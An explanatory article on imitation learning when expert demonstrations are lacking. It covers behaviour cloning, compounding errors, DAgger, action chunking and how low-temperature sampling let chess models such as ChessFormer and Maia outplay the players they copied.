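# Imitation learning without expert demonstrations: volunteer play, scripted bots, self-play and skill ceilings

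## Demonstrations, rewards and the ways expert data can be missing

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, a program that chooses actions, learns a task from records of someone else doing it. The idea goes back to the late 1980s, when Dean Pomerleau's ALVINN system learned to steer a van from recordings of human driving. Engineers now use it for robot arms, video-game characters and programs that suggest medical treatments. Accounts of the subject usually assume good data. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (Santana, 2025), for example, starts from "a dataset consisting of expert demonstrations". For many tasks nobody has such a dataset, so the engineer must find something else for the agent to copy or train it without copying. It is not obvious how good an agent can become either way.

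### A board game nobody has mastered

Suppose someone invented a board game called Cornerstone last week. Black and White take turns placing a stone on any empty cell of a seven-by-seven board. The first player whose stones occupy the four corners of a square wins. The square can be any size, but its sides must be parallel to the edges of the board. If the board fills up first, the game is a draw. The rules take a minute to learn, and so far everybody plays badly.

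A state is the situation in which a player has to choose, here the arrangement of stones on the board. An action is one of the choices available, of which there are 49 on the first move and 48 on the next. A policy is the rule by which a player chooses an action in each state. It usually gives every action a probability, written π(a|s) for action a in state s, and the probabilities for any one state add up to 1. A complete beginner might give each opening move a probability of 1/49, while a player who likes the centre might give that cell 0.9. A trajectory is the full sequence of states and actions in a game, from the empty board to the end.

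A reward is a number the agent receives after an action that measures how desirable the result was. The return is the sum of the rewards along a trajectory. Santana's general definition also shrinks later rewards by a discount factor, but a short game doesn't need one. In Cornerstone every move except the last earns 0, so the return is +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. *GameSmith* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses the same convention for two-player games that a language model invented.

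A demonstrator is a person or program that produced the recorded play an agent copies. An expert is a demonstrator who plays at or near the best level known for the task. In a game that is one week old, the best known level may be poor, so calling its top player an expert would not mean much.

### Two training objectives

Imagine that a club has kept a record of a few hundred games of Cornerstone. Behaviour cloning, the simplest form of imitation learning, cuts these games up into pairs, each consisting of a state and the action that the player took there, and trains a neural network to predict the action from the state. If there are M pairs and θ stands for the network's adjustable parameters, training looks for the θ that minimises

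L(θ) = −(1/M) Σ log π(aᵢ | sᵢ, θ).

Each pair contributes a penalty that depends only on the probability the network gave to the recorded move. With natural logarithms, the penalty is 0.69 for a probability of 0.5 and 4.61 for a probability of 0.01. Suppose one position occurs ten times in the club's record, and the players chose the centre seven times and a corner three times. The average penalty over these ten pairs is lowest, at about 0.61, when the network gives the centre 0.7 and the corner 0.3. A network that gave the centre a probability of 1 would incur an infinite penalty on the other three pairs. Behaviour cloning therefore trains the network to match how often the players chose each move in a position.

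*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) describes minimising the logarithmic penalty as maximum likelihood estimation of the demonstrator's distribution over whole trajectories. As the data grow, the clone's distribution converges to the demonstrator's, provided the network can represent the demonstrator's policy. The formula doesn't include the result of a game, so the winner's and loser's moves count equally.

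Reinforcement learning, which means training an agent by trial and error, uses the result and needs no record of anyone else's play. Its objective is to maximise the expected return,

J(θ) = E[R(τ)],

where τ is a trajectory that the agent produces by following its own policy, R(τ) is the return of that trajectory, and E denotes the average over all the trajectories that might occur. An agent that wins half its games of Cornerstone, draws a fifth and loses the rest has an expected return of 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2. The figure holds only against a particular opponent.

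The policy gradient, a common way to raise J, adjusts the log-probabilities of the agent's actions after each game in proportion to R(τ) − b, where the baseline b is typically an estimate of the agent's expected return. If our agent averages 0.2, a win pushes its moves up with weight 0.8 and a loss pushes them down with weight 1.2. Behaviour cloning also pushes up log-probabilities, but of the demonstrator's actions, and always with weight 1. An agent that loses every game learns nothing from the policy gradient once b has settled at −1, because the weight is then zero.

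Behaviour cloning therefore needs recorded actions, but it can train an agent without a reward and without playing any games. Reinforcement learning needs a reward and a great many attempts. Verma, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring General Intelligence with Generated Games*, trained agents on small two-player games with a million time steps for each game. This is practical when a computer can simulate the board. It is much harder with a physical robot because, as Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) point out in *Physical AI*, each attempt takes time, equipment, energy and often a person's labour to reset the scene, and a failure may break something. The reward can also be hard to define. The rules of Cornerstone provide one, but somebody has to devise a numerical measure of a well-tidied kitchen. Bloesch, Wulfmeier and colleagues (2025), in *Value from Observations*, list the labour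 of engineering rewards among their reasons for preferring imitation.

### Measuring strength with Elo ratings

Expected return against one opponent is an awkward measure when there are many players of different strengths. Games researchers mostly use Elo ratings instead, a system that the physicist and chess master Arpad Elo devised for chess. Each player has a number, and the difference D between two players' numbers determines the stronger player's expected score, with a win counting 1 and a draw one half:

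expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400)).

A player with a 200-point lead has an expected score of 1/(1 + 10^(−0.5)), or about 0.76. The rating regulations of FIDE (2023), the international chess federation, use a table instead of the formula and give 0.76 for any lead from 198 to 206 points. Over a hundred games, this could mean 76 wins and 24 losses, or 60 wins, 32 draws and 8 losses. If wins, draws and losses are scored as +1, 0 and −1, the expected return is 0.52.

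Under FIDE's rules, a player's rating changes by a constant K times the difference between the actual and expected score. If K is 20, a player rated 200 points above their opponent gains 4.8 points for a win and drops 15.2 for a loss.

Ratings only compare players within the pool for which they were computed. If the members of the Cornerstone club play only each other, their ratings will show who is best and by how much, but not how far the best player is from good play. A 2,000 in that club also can't be compared with a 2,000 in chess.

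### Five ways to lack expert data

Cornerstone began as the most extreme case, a task nobody had ever performed. Language models can now produce hundreds of such games. Verma and colleagues had OpenAI's o1 model write rulebooks for 1,000 two-player games and then program them, and 126 passed the researchers' filters. In one, Prime Claim, players take turns claiming the numbers from 1 to 25. Claiming a prime or composite number adds its value to the player's score, but a composite also gives the opponent the sum of its factors. The only human play was in ten games that the researchers tried by hand to check the code. They trained opponents by reinforcement learning. Each agent played against random moves for the first quarter of its training and against earlier versions of itself after that. For 26 other invented games, Li and colleagues generated the missing demonstrations by having a large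 language model play against itself, and then trained a smaller model to copy its play.

The only record of a task may also be beginners' play. The ARC Prize Foundation publishes ARC-AGI-3, a set of 135 small puzzle games without instructions, so players have to work out the rules and even the goal. For ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, the foundation paid members of the public about $130 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each game they solved, and allowed them one attempt at each game. It then released 342 step-by-step replays of 25 of the games, which ranged from one that all ten players solved to one that two of fourteen solved. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) distinguishes the best first attempt from the optimal playthrough by someone who already understands the game. The difference is the actions spent exploring and learning the mechanics. The foundation collected the replays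 to measure AI systems against people, and a clone trained on them would copy the exploration along with the solutions.

Records of expert play are sometimes plentiful but leave out the experts' actions. The internet is full of videos of skilled video-game play, for example, but they show what happened on the screen, not which buttons the player pressed. In their survey *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era*, Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis (2025) use "demonstrations" only for records that include actions and call records of states alone "observations". The distinction doesn't matter for Cornerstone, because two successive photographs of the board reveal the move. Actions in video games can be harder to infer. *Pixels to Keys* (2026) mentions a car that turns while driving against a wall, where the picture barely changes even though the player is steering.

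Researchers have found partial ways to recover players' inputs from video. Some players overlay their videos with an image of a game controller that displays their inputs. For *NitroGen* (2026), researchers gathered 38,739 such videos, covering more than 1,000 games and averaging an hour and fifty minutes each, and trained a model to read the inputs off the overlay. They then masked the overlay so that an agent learning from the videos could not read the inputs directly. Where no overlay exists, an inverse dynamics model trained on a smaller set of recordings that include actions can guess the action from changes in the picture. According to *D2E* (2025), a project called VPT labelled YouTube videos of Minecraft this way in 2022 but was confined to that game. *D2E* describes a model that also infers actions in games absent from its training data.

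In robotics, the problem is more often that experts are few or their time is expensive. A person usually demonstrates a task by teleoperation, driving the robot by remote control while software records every command. Bloesch and colleagues observe that good recordings that include actions often require elaborate equipment of this sort. According to *What Novice Operators See Changes What the Policy Learns* (2026), imitation learning increasingly relies on novices for reasons like these, although they produce fewer successful demonstrations than experts and repeat the task less consistently. In that study, 18 novices and 4 experts steered a simulated robot hand to put a mug in a box. Novices who saw the hand in its real shape succeeded in 320 of 600 attempts.

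Some tasks are too hard for any human to do well. One is choosing the order in which a factory should send a batch of jobs through the same series of machines to minimize total completion time. Twenty jobs can be ordered in about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ ways. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis describe a 2024 scheduling system that cloned a policy from a heuristic algorithm's demonstrations, and the policy then handled much larger batches than those it had trained on. They note that an algorithm of this kind is typically the demonstrator when there are no human experts. A person can still write down an order, though not a good one, so playing Go better than any human is a clearer example of a task people can't demonstrate. AlphaGo Zero did this in 2017 without human games to copy.

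These situations can overlap, and they do not all have the same remedy. It may be possible to recover missing actions from a video, but when there is no expert, something else has to take the expert's place.

### Three substitutes and an open question

Volunteers, paid or unpaid, can supply actions for software to record, even if most of them are new to the task. For *CrowdMAPS* (2026), researchers recruited 47 people to mark alternative target positions for a robot arm, and more than three quarters of them had no experience with robot arms. A scripted bot plays by hand-written rules or by search, without having learned from play, and can generate as many games as anyone wants. For Cornerstone, a few lines of code would be enough for a bot that completes a square when possible, blocks the opponent's when necessary and otherwise moves at random. In self-play, the agent plays against itself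 or its earlier versions, producing both the games and the results it learns from.

None of these sources guarantees good play, and in a new game all of them will probably begin with bad play. Whether the agent can improve beyond that level depends on the skill ceiling, the highest performance a training method can reach given the quality of the play it learns from. Imitation researchers mostly aim no higher than the demonstrator's level. Bloesch and colleagues write that they do not expect their agent to outperform the expert. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis call the idea that an imitator might do so a common point of confusion, though they list exceptions.

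Suppose the best member of the Cornerstone club is rated 200 points above the average member, and so scores about 0.76 against that player. Can an agent whose only data is the club's games score more than 0.76 against the average member, and if so, where does the extra skill come from?

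## Why an imitator is limited by its demonstrators and usually falls below them

An agent that copied the Cornerstone club's games perfectly, and chose each move as often as the members do, would play like an average member. It would score about 0.5 against an average member, while the best member scores 0.76. *Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) proves a general version of this claim. The proof needs several premises, and if one is false, an imitator can sometimes beat its demonstrators.

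### The ceiling argument

Suppose k players contributed equally to a record, and player i chooses action a in state s with probability πᵢ(a|s). The share of a among the recorded actions in that state is then the average of the players' probabilities:

π̄(a|s) = (1/k) Σ πᵢ(a|s).

The argument has four premises.

1. The training loss is lowest when the model reproduces the mixture π̄, as in the earlier position with seven centre moves and three corner moves. In general, the average penalty in a state equals the entropy of π̄, which the model cannot change, plus the Kullback–Leibler divergence between π̄ and the model, which is zero only when the two match.
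2. Expected reward is linear in the mixture. If r(s,a) is the reward for action a in state s, the expected reward of a policy in that state is Σ π(a|s) r(s,a). Averaging the players' probabilities therefore averages their rewards too.
3. The agent acts by sampling, which means drawing each action with the probability that the model gives it.
4. The agent meets the same situations as in training, and every player contributed equally to the record of each one.

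With unlimited data and a network that can represent any policy, training ends at π̄. If R(π) is the expected reward of a policy averaged over the situations in the test, then

R(π̄) = (1/k) Σ R(πᵢ) ≤ maxᵢ R(πᵢ),

because an average cannot exceed the largest number in it. This is Proposition 1 of *Transcendence*: whoever the demonstrators are, at least one of them does as well as the sampled imitator or better.

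Consider a single position in which move w wins and moves x, y and z all lose. Three players have these habits:

| | w (wins) | x | y | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Player A | 60% | 40% | 0% | 0% |
| Player B | 50% | 0% | 50% | 0% |
| Player C | 40% | 0% | 0% | 60% |
| Clone of all three | 50% | 13.3% | 16.7% | 20% |

The clone wins 50% of the time, ten points less than A. It makes every player's mistakes, each a third as often as the player it came from. Taking more of the data from A narrows the gap but doesn't close it. If A supplied 80% of the data and the others 10% each, the clone would win 57%.

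The proof treats each decision separately, but in a game each move determines which positions come next. The conclusion also holds for whole games if the clone can see all the moves so far and faces the same opponents as its demonstrators. A perfect clone then reproduces the club's mixture of trajectories, so its expected return is the average of the members' returns.

### Which premise each escape denies

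The simplest fix is for the clone to always choose its most probable move instead of sampling. In the position above, that move is w, so the clone would win every time. This is equivalent to lowering the sampling temperature to zero.

Other methods change the training loss. If good games count for more than bad ones, the policy that minimizes the loss is no longer the plain mixture of the demonstrators' play. Reinforcement learning and self-play depart further from imitation, because the agent learns from the results of its own actions and doesn't need to match anyone else's.

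If the demonstrators don't contribute equally, as the last premise assumes, a clone can outscore all of them. Suppose player A always solves the first of two puzzles and never the second, and player B does the reverse. On a test that sets both puzzles equally often, each player scores 50%, and so does a clone that learned from equal numbers of attempts by both. But players who can choose their puzzles will tend to choose the ones they are good at. If 90% of the recorded attempts at each puzzle came from the player who can solve it, the clone would score 90%, even though it samples its actions. Zhang and colleagues mention that unequal weighting might allow an imitator to surpass its demonstrators, but leave the analysis to later work.

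The linearity premise holds for the average result of single attempts but not for the best of several, as the same two puzzles show. Given three tries at each puzzle, A and B still score 50%, because each repeats the same answer. The clone that learned from equal numbers of attempts by A and B picks between their answers at random, so it solves each puzzle within three tries with probability 1 − 0.5³, or 87.5%.

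Finally, an agent may meet situations that its demonstrators never faced. These hurt an imitator's performance far more often than they help it, though they did help the cloned scheduling policy that Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis describe.

### The imitation gap

The ceiling limits even a perfect copy. The imitation gap is how far an actual copy falls below its demonstrator, or below the average of its demonstrators if there are several. If the clone of A, B and C won only 45% of the time, it would be 15 points behind A. Five of those points would be an imitation gap, and the other ten would remain even after perfect training. More games from the same players could close the imitation gap but would not raise the ceiling.

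*Efficient Imitation under Misspecification* (2025) distinguishes three reasons an imitator can fall short of the expert: optimisation errors, too few demonstrations, and misspecification, which means that the learner's class of policies does not include the expert's. Neither a better algorithm nor more computation removes the misspecification error.

An imitator can also be misled when its demonstrator acted on information that nobody recorded. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (Shao, 2025) gives a similar example from airline pricing. Ticket prices and sales both rise in the holiday season, so an agent that learns from past prices and sales may conclude that higher prices always drive higher sales.

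### How small errors compound

These errors can compound because each action influences the next state. A driving agent that steers slightly too far left sees the road from an angle that was rare in its training data, so its next action is more likely to be wrong too. It may soon reach a place its demonstrator never went, where it has no recorded action to copy.

Suppose a clone has a 1% chance of making an unrecoverable mistake at each step. It would then fail in about 87% of 200-step episodes (1 − 0.99²⁰⁰). It would still look excellent on a conventional test, where it would predict 99% of the expert's actions correctly.

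Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, turned this observation into a bound. Suppose that each step costs between 0 and 1, that an episode has T steps, and that the clone disagrees with the expert with probability ε in the states the expert visits. Then

expected cost of the clone ≤ expected cost of the expert + T²ε.

The bound grows with the square of T because a longer task gives the clone more chances to make a mistake and leaves more steps for each mistake to affect. Doubling the length of the task therefore quadruples the bound. With T = 200 and ε = 0.01, the bound allows an extra loss of 400, but no agent can lose more than 200 in 200 steps, so the bound guarantees nothing for a clone that is 99% accurate.

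The quadratic growth is more than an artefact of the proof. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) recounts an example by Kääriäinen in which a learner predicts each item of a sequence from the one before. In training it sees the correct previous item, but afterwards it sees only its own last prediction. For an error rate of 1% and 200 items, Kääriäinen's formula gives about 76 expected mistakes, compared with two if errors did not affect later predictions.

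### DAgger, and why it needs an expert on call

Since the trouble comes from states that the expert never visited, an obvious remedy is to find out what the expert would do there. Ross and colleagues proposed a procedure for this called DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation:

1. Record the expert performing the task, and train a first policy to copy the recordings.
2. Let the current policy perform the task, and save the states it reaches.
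3. Ask the expert which action they would take in each of those states.
4. Add these new pairs of states and actions to all the earlier data, and train the next policy on the whole collection.
5. Repeat from step 2, and finally keep the policy that does best on a validation test.

In the early rounds, when the policy is still poor, the expert can make some of the moves in step 2 to avoid wasting time in states that a better policy would never reach.

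With DAgger, the extra loss is at most about uTε plus a constant, where ε is the policy's error rate in the states it reaches itself. The factor u measures how much one wrong action can add to the loss if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. A kart driver who drifts wide can be back on the racing line within seconds, so u is small and the bound grows only in proportion to T. If the kart goes over a cliff, even the expert cannot rescue it, so u may be as large as T and the bound is quadratic again. DAgger's guarantee is therefore weakest for the unrecoverable slips in the 200-step example.

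Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a kart-racing game, where the expert was a human, and on Super Mario Bros., where the expert was a near-optimal planning program. DAgger outperformed earlier methods in both games.

DAgger cannot run on archived recordings alone. The states in step 2 depend on the mistakes of a policy that did not exist when the recordings were made, so an expert has to be available to label them. In Cornerstone, a club member would have to go through the agent's games after every round of training and name a move for each position. A program that plays well can do this indefinitely, but a person will get tired. DAgger brings the learner closer to the expert's level by showing it how the expert recovers from mistakes, but it does not raise the ceiling, because the labels are still the expert's own choices.

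### Cloning on long tasks with the logarithmic loss

For more than a decade, the quadratic bound was the standard theoretical case against plain behaviour cloning on long tasks. In 2024, *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* showed that the bound was too pessimistic about the method that engineers actually use. The older analysis counts wrong predictions, whereas most engineers minimise the logarithmic penalty. Take an expert who always chooses the same action in a given state, and a clone that learns from n recorded trajectories by minimising that penalty. With probability at least 1 − δ,

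J(expert) − J(clone) ≤ 8R log(2|Π|/δ) / n,

where J is the expected return, R is the largest total reward that a trajectory can earn, and |Π| is the number of candidate policies from which training selects. The length of the task does not appear. With R = 1, a million candidate policies and δ = 0.05, about 1,400 recordings guarantee a gap of no more than 0.1, whether the task takes 20 steps or 2,000.

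The proof compares whole trajectories instead of single steps. If the expert and the clone start in the same state and face the same random events, they remain in identical states until their actions first differ. The probability that their actions ever differ is therefore the same whether one follows the expert's path or the clone's. If their actions never differ, there is no loss; otherwise, the loss is at most R. Training with the logarithmic penalty reduces the probability of any difference in proportion to 1/n, however long the trajectories are.

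The calculation that gave 13% is still correct for a clone that slips on 1% of steps, but the expected slip rate is lower for longer tasks. If slips are spread evenly along the trajectory, the rate per step must fall as the task gets longer to keep the probability of any disagreement below a fixed limit. Longer recordings also contain more decisions to learn from.

The result holds under three conditions. The expert's policy must be among the candidates the learner chooses from. The total reward must not grow with the length of the task, a condition met by games scored only on the final result. And the policy must use the same parameters at every step, as nearly all neural networks do, so that a longer task does not add parameters to learn. If every step earns a reward, the bound grows in proportion to length. If the learner must also fit a separate policy for every step, the growth is quadratic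 again.

Foster, Block and Misra tested their prediction on a simulated walking robot in tasks of 50 to 500 steps and on the Atari game BeamRider in tasks of 50 to 300. The gap did not increase with task length, and on BeamRider it shrank slightly. They also proved that under the same conditions no algorithm can improve on the bound for every class of policies, even if it can question the expert during training. But they accept that questioning the expert often helps in practice, and suggest that the usual theoretical assumptions are too coarse to explain why.

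Experts who vary their actions are harder to copy. With n recordings, the guaranteed gap then shrinks only in proportion to 1/√n, so halving it takes four times as many recordings instead of twice as many. When every step earns a reward, the number of recordings needed can grow with the square of the task's length. The same applies to records that pool many players. Even if each member of the Cornerstone club always made the same move in a given position, different members would choose different moves, so a clone of the whole club would be copying a variable expert.

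Work since 2024 has mostly examined what happens when one of the conditions fails. According to *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (2025), errors can again build up along the sequence when the model is misspecified, meaning it cannot represent the expert. An algorithm with unlimited computing time could avoid this, but any efficient algorithm can reduce the buildup only to a limited extent.

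### Continuous actions

A Cornerstone player chooses one of at most 49 cells, so a clone can match an expert's move exactly. But a steering angle can take any value in a range, so a clone will almost never match the expert's angle exactly. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) shows why this undermines the earlier guarantees. Both the quadratic bound and the 2024 result require a learner that often matches the expert exactly, but a learner with n examples of a simple continuous function can reduce its error to around 1/n and still never produce an exact match.

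Their main theorem concerns control tasks that look easy. The expert is smooth and deterministic, and the system is stable, so the effects of a disturbance die away exponentially. Yet in some of these tasks, the imitator's error when it acts is at least proportional to 1.05ᴴ times the error achievable on the expert's data, up to a fixed cap, where H is the number of steps. Over 200 steps, that factor is about 17,000. The theorem covers every method that learns only from the recordings and returns a smooth policy based on the current state, provided that any random noise in the policy has the same distribution in every state.

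The proof uses two systems that look the same in the recordings. The expert's control strategy for either one would destabilise the other, so whichever strategy the learner imitates, it may amplify its own errors. Doing nothing would be safe, since both systems settle down when left alone, but it would be a bad imitation of the expert. In a simulation of such a system, applying no control eventually produced smaller errors than any of the learned policies.

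This is a worst case. The walking robot in the 2024 experiments also had continuous actions but showed no such growth. The theorem is most useful as a guide to what might help.

One option is to round the actions to discrete values. *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization* (Cao and Xie, 2026) proves that the performance lost to rounding grows only polynomially with the length of the task, provided the system is stable and the policies are smooth in a probabilistic sense. Dividing each action's range into fixed bins is safer than letting a network learn the categories, because learned categories may round accurately on the expert's data but still produce a policy that changes abruptly between neighbouring states.

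Another option is action chunking, in which the policy chooses several actions at once and carries them out without using new observations. In *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025) prove that sufficiently long chunks prevent errors from growing exponentially if the system is stable on its own. For other systems, they recommend adding random noise to some of the expert's actions during recording, so that the data includes the expert correcting small deviations. On a simulated running robot, enough noise worked about as well as methods that query the expert repeatedly. This makes the approach attractive for recording volunteers, who aren't needed after the recording ends.

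Robotics engineers adopted action chunking, in which a policy chooses several actions at once, before anyone could properly explain why it works. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues, 2026) compares policies trained on Libero-90, a set of 90 simulated manipulation tasks with 50 successful human demonstrations each. Policies that chose one action at a time succeeded in 68.9% of attempts, against 89.2% with chunking. Since every recorded demonstration succeeded, chunking cut the gap between the policies and the recordings from 31 percentage points to 11.

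Chunking was also unnecessary on these tasks. A policy that chose a single action at every step, based on what the camera had recorded several steps earlier, succeeded in 94.0% of attempts. Lazzati and colleagues give two reasons why older observations worked better than current ones. First, the agent has had less time to drift away from the demonstrations at the time of an earlier observation. Second, demonstrators pause, for example when they reach the handle of a drawer they are opening. The robot then stops for several steps while the image hardly changes. A policy given only the current image learns to wait with some probability and move with some probability, so it may set off at the wrong moment. A delayed policy still receives images of the approach to the handle and can use them to time the pause.

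The accompanying theorem shows that the error of a single-step policy can grow as fast as 2ᴴ, while chunks or delays of k steps reduce the bound to (k + 1)^(H/k). The theorem explains the direction of the effect, but with H = 200 and k = 10 the bound is still 11²⁰, too large to be useful for estimating the effect's size. Delay also explains only part of the benefit of chunking. On a harder task, hanging a tool on a frame, single-step policies succeeded in 28.0% of attempts, delayed policies in 51.6% and chunked ones in 75.2%. A policy that picked its delay at random at each step reached 71.8%. Lazzati and colleagues conclude that a chunked policy behaves like a group of policies with different delays, whose errors partly cancel.

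### Noisy demonstrators

All these guarantees compare the imitator with the demonstrator as recorded, but often the goal is to match how the demonstrator plays without mistakes. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (Sriraman, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies how much data a learner needs to match a good policy when the expert follows it with probability 1 − η at each step and otherwise acts according to some source of noise.

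If the learner has only recordings, the number it needs in the worst case grows in proportion to (1 − η)^−(H+2), where η is the fraction of steps with noise and H is the number of steps in the task. For a 200-step task, noise on 1% of steps multiplies this number by about 8, and noise on 5% multiplies it by about 32,000. At 5%, only about one recording in 28,500 would be free of errors, so the recordings rarely show what good play looks like late in the task.

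If the learner can ask the noisy expert about states it reaches itself, as in DAgger, the requirement grows only polynomially with length. A wrong answer then does limited harm because it mislabels one state without changing where the learner goes next, and further answers can outvote it.

Sriraman and colleagues tried this with small language models that had to add 31 numbers modulo 7, writing out the intermediate steps. The teacher had a 20% chance of going wrong at each token, and after its first error everything it wrote was random. The student model learned nothing from behaviour cloning on the teacher's solutions. It also learned nothing from standard on-policy distillation, even after more than a million queries. In that method, a relative of DAgger, the student samples its own solutions and the teacher's probabilities serve as the training signal. The researchers' variant differed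 mainly in that the student always wrote its most probable token when producing solutions for the teacher to assess. A student trained this way reached perfect accuracy, far above the teacher's.

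## How an imitator of many players can outperform each of them

The clone of players A, B and C could win more often than any of them by always playing its most probable move. Whether this works with other players depends on how often they make the same mistakes as each other.

### Low-temperature sampling as a vote

An agent does not have to use its policy's probabilities as they stand. It can first adjust them with a parameter called the temperature, τ:

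π_τ(a|s) = π(a|s)^(1/τ) / Σ_b π(b|s)^(1/τ).

A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged. Lower temperatures shift probability towards the most likely moves, and in the limit of 0 the top move gets all of it. Low-temperature sampling uses temperatures near 0. The clone of A, B and C gave the winning move, w, a probability of 50% and no other move more than 20%. At a temperature of 0.5 it would play w about 75% of the time, compared with A's 60%, and at 0.25 about 96% of the time.

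*Transcendence*, in which Zhang and colleagues proved the ceiling result, describes low-temperature sampling as a majority vote among the demonstrators. More exactly, each player has one vote and divides it among the moves in proportion to how often they play them. The move with the largest total wins, even if that total is less than half. Here w gets 1.5 of the three votes. Player C prefers z, but neither A nor B ever plays it, so z gets only 0.6.

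The vote goes wrong when the players make the same mistake. Suppose their habits were these instead:

| | w (wins) | x (loses) |
|---|---|---|
| Player A | 60% | 40% |
| Player B | 40% | 60% |
| Player C | 30% | 70% |
| Clone that samples | 43.3% | 56.7% |
| Clone that plays its top move | 0% | 100% |

The clone that samples its moves still wins as often as the average player, but the one that always plays its top move loses every time and so does worse than C, the weakest of the three players.

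An agent at low temperature gains in positions where the demonstrators' most popular move is good and loses in positions where that move is a mistake. Whether it is stronger than its demonstrators over a whole game depends on how often each kind of position occurs and how much the choice of move there affects the result.

### When the most probable move is the best one

Three further propositions in *Transcendence* give conditions under which the vote succeeds. Proposition 2 reduces the question of temperature to a question about the top move. If always playing the top move earns a higher expected reward than the best demonstrator does, then so does sampling at every temperature below some threshold, and the converse also holds. The expected reward approaches its limit smoothly as the temperature falls to 0, so a policy close enough to the limit keeps the advantage. (Zhang and colleagues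 define temperature with exponentials of the probabilities instead of powers, but the limit is the same.)

Proposition 3 concerns a single demonstrator who plays a random move with probability ρ and otherwise plays the best move. Take a Cornerstone position with 48 legal moves, one of which is best, and let ρ be 0.9. The player chooses the best move with probability 0.1 + 0.9/48, or 11.9%, and each of the others with probability 1.9%. A perfect clone at temperature 0 always picks the player's most likely move, so it plays the best move every time. The vote here is among one player's many attempts at the same position.

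Proposition 4 replaces the erratic player with several specialists. Each always plays the best move in one kind of position and moves at random in all others. With ten specialists and 48 legal moves, the best move again gets 11.9% of the combined vote and every other move gets 1.9%, so the move with the most votes is the best one in all ten kinds of position. To outperform every specialist, the imitator must be tested on at least two kinds of position, because the relevant specialist is already perfect on a test with only one.

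Both results assume that wrong moves are spread evenly over the board, but beginners' mistakes rarely are. If the nine specialists who don't know the best move all played the same tempting wrong move a fifth of the time, that move would get 18% of the vote and the best move less than 12%.

### The ChessFormer experiment

To test whether real players' mistakes scatter enough, Zhang and colleagues trained a chess program called ChessFormer on games from Lichess, a free chess website. The games came from an archive of about a billion played from January to October 2023. They trained three models, on games by players rated no higher than 1000, 1300 and 1500 respectively. Each was a transformer, the type of neural network behind language models, with 50 million parameters. The models received games as text, without a picture of the board, the rules or the players' ratings, and learned to predict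 the next character.

The researchers measured strength by playing the models against Stockfish, a conventional chess engine with adjustable levels. They had three Stockfish levels play several hundred games against established bots on Lichess, which gave the levels ratings of about 1552, 1842 and 2142. Each ChessFormer model then played 100 games against each level. A model lost the game if it failed to produce a legal move in five attempts. The ratings are on the Glicko-2 scale, a descendant of Elo that also tracks how uncertain each rating is.

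At a temperature of 0.001, the models with caps of 1000 and 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500, roughly 500 and 200 points above their caps. They exceeded their caps only at low temperatures, as the theory predicts. Under the Elo formula, a 500-point lead corresponds to an expected score of about 0.95. On Lichess, it is the difference between a weak player and an ordinary one. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg, 2020) reports a mean rating of 1525 on the site, with 5% of players below 1000.

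The model trained on data capped at a rating of 1500 did not exceed that rating. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the players it learned from were too alike. They suggest that a 1000-rated player may resemble a 1500-rated player who makes random mistakes, but that a 1500-rated player does not resemble a 2000-rated player who makes them. As support, they measured how evenly players' choices were spread for positions with more than 100 recorded moves in a sample of a million games. The choices were most evenly spread in the data capped at 1000 and least evenly spread in the data capped at 1500.

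This evidence is suggestive but thin. It comes from three models and about 3,000 common positions, mostly from openings and endgames because nearly every middlegame position is unique. None of the models got much beyond a rating of 1500, so the cause could also be a limit on how well a small network can play chess from text alone.

After about move 15, there is usually only one recorded move in any exact position, so no other player can outvote the one who made it. For the voting account to hold, the network must treat similar positions alike and pool the votes across them. Zhang and colleagues found that ChessFormer's internal representations grouped positions partly by who was winning, which makes such pooling plausible.

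The researchers also examined where the extra strength came from, using 100 games that the model with a cap of 1000 had played against the weakest Stockfish level at a temperature of 0.001. For every move the model made, they sampled 100 moves at a temperature of 1 and had Stockfish estimate the chance of winning after each. Compared with a temperature of 1, the low temperature raised the average estimated chance of winning by 2.15 percentage points, from 37.8% to just under 40%. The chance changed little in most positions but rose by more than five points in some.

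This fits the way weak players lose. They may play sensibly for 20 moves and then give away a queen. If different players blunder in different positions, the sensible move will be the most common choice in almost every position, and a clone that always plays it will avoid most of the blunders. The clone doesn't need to learn anything about chess that its demonstrators didn't know. It matched Stockfish's first choice on only 29.6% of moves, compared with 22.6% at a temperature of 1.

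### Stronger players are harder to outvote

Before ChessFormer, Maia also played better than the people it copied. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg's paper introduced Maia as a set of nine networks, each trained to predict the moves of Lichess players within a 100-point rating range, from 1100–1199 up to 1900–1999. The networks were meant to play like people, mistakes included. *Introducing Maia, a human-like neural network chess engine*, by Anderson, McIlroy and colleagues, announced the bots on Lichess and reported that each played above the level of its training data. It compared a game against the weakest version to playing "a committee of 1100-rated players".

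The project's code page, Maia Chess, attributes the extra strength to the models making the "average move" of a player at their level. "Most likely move" would be more accurate, since moves can't be averaged. The bots play their network's top prediction without looking ahead, which makes them another case of voting.

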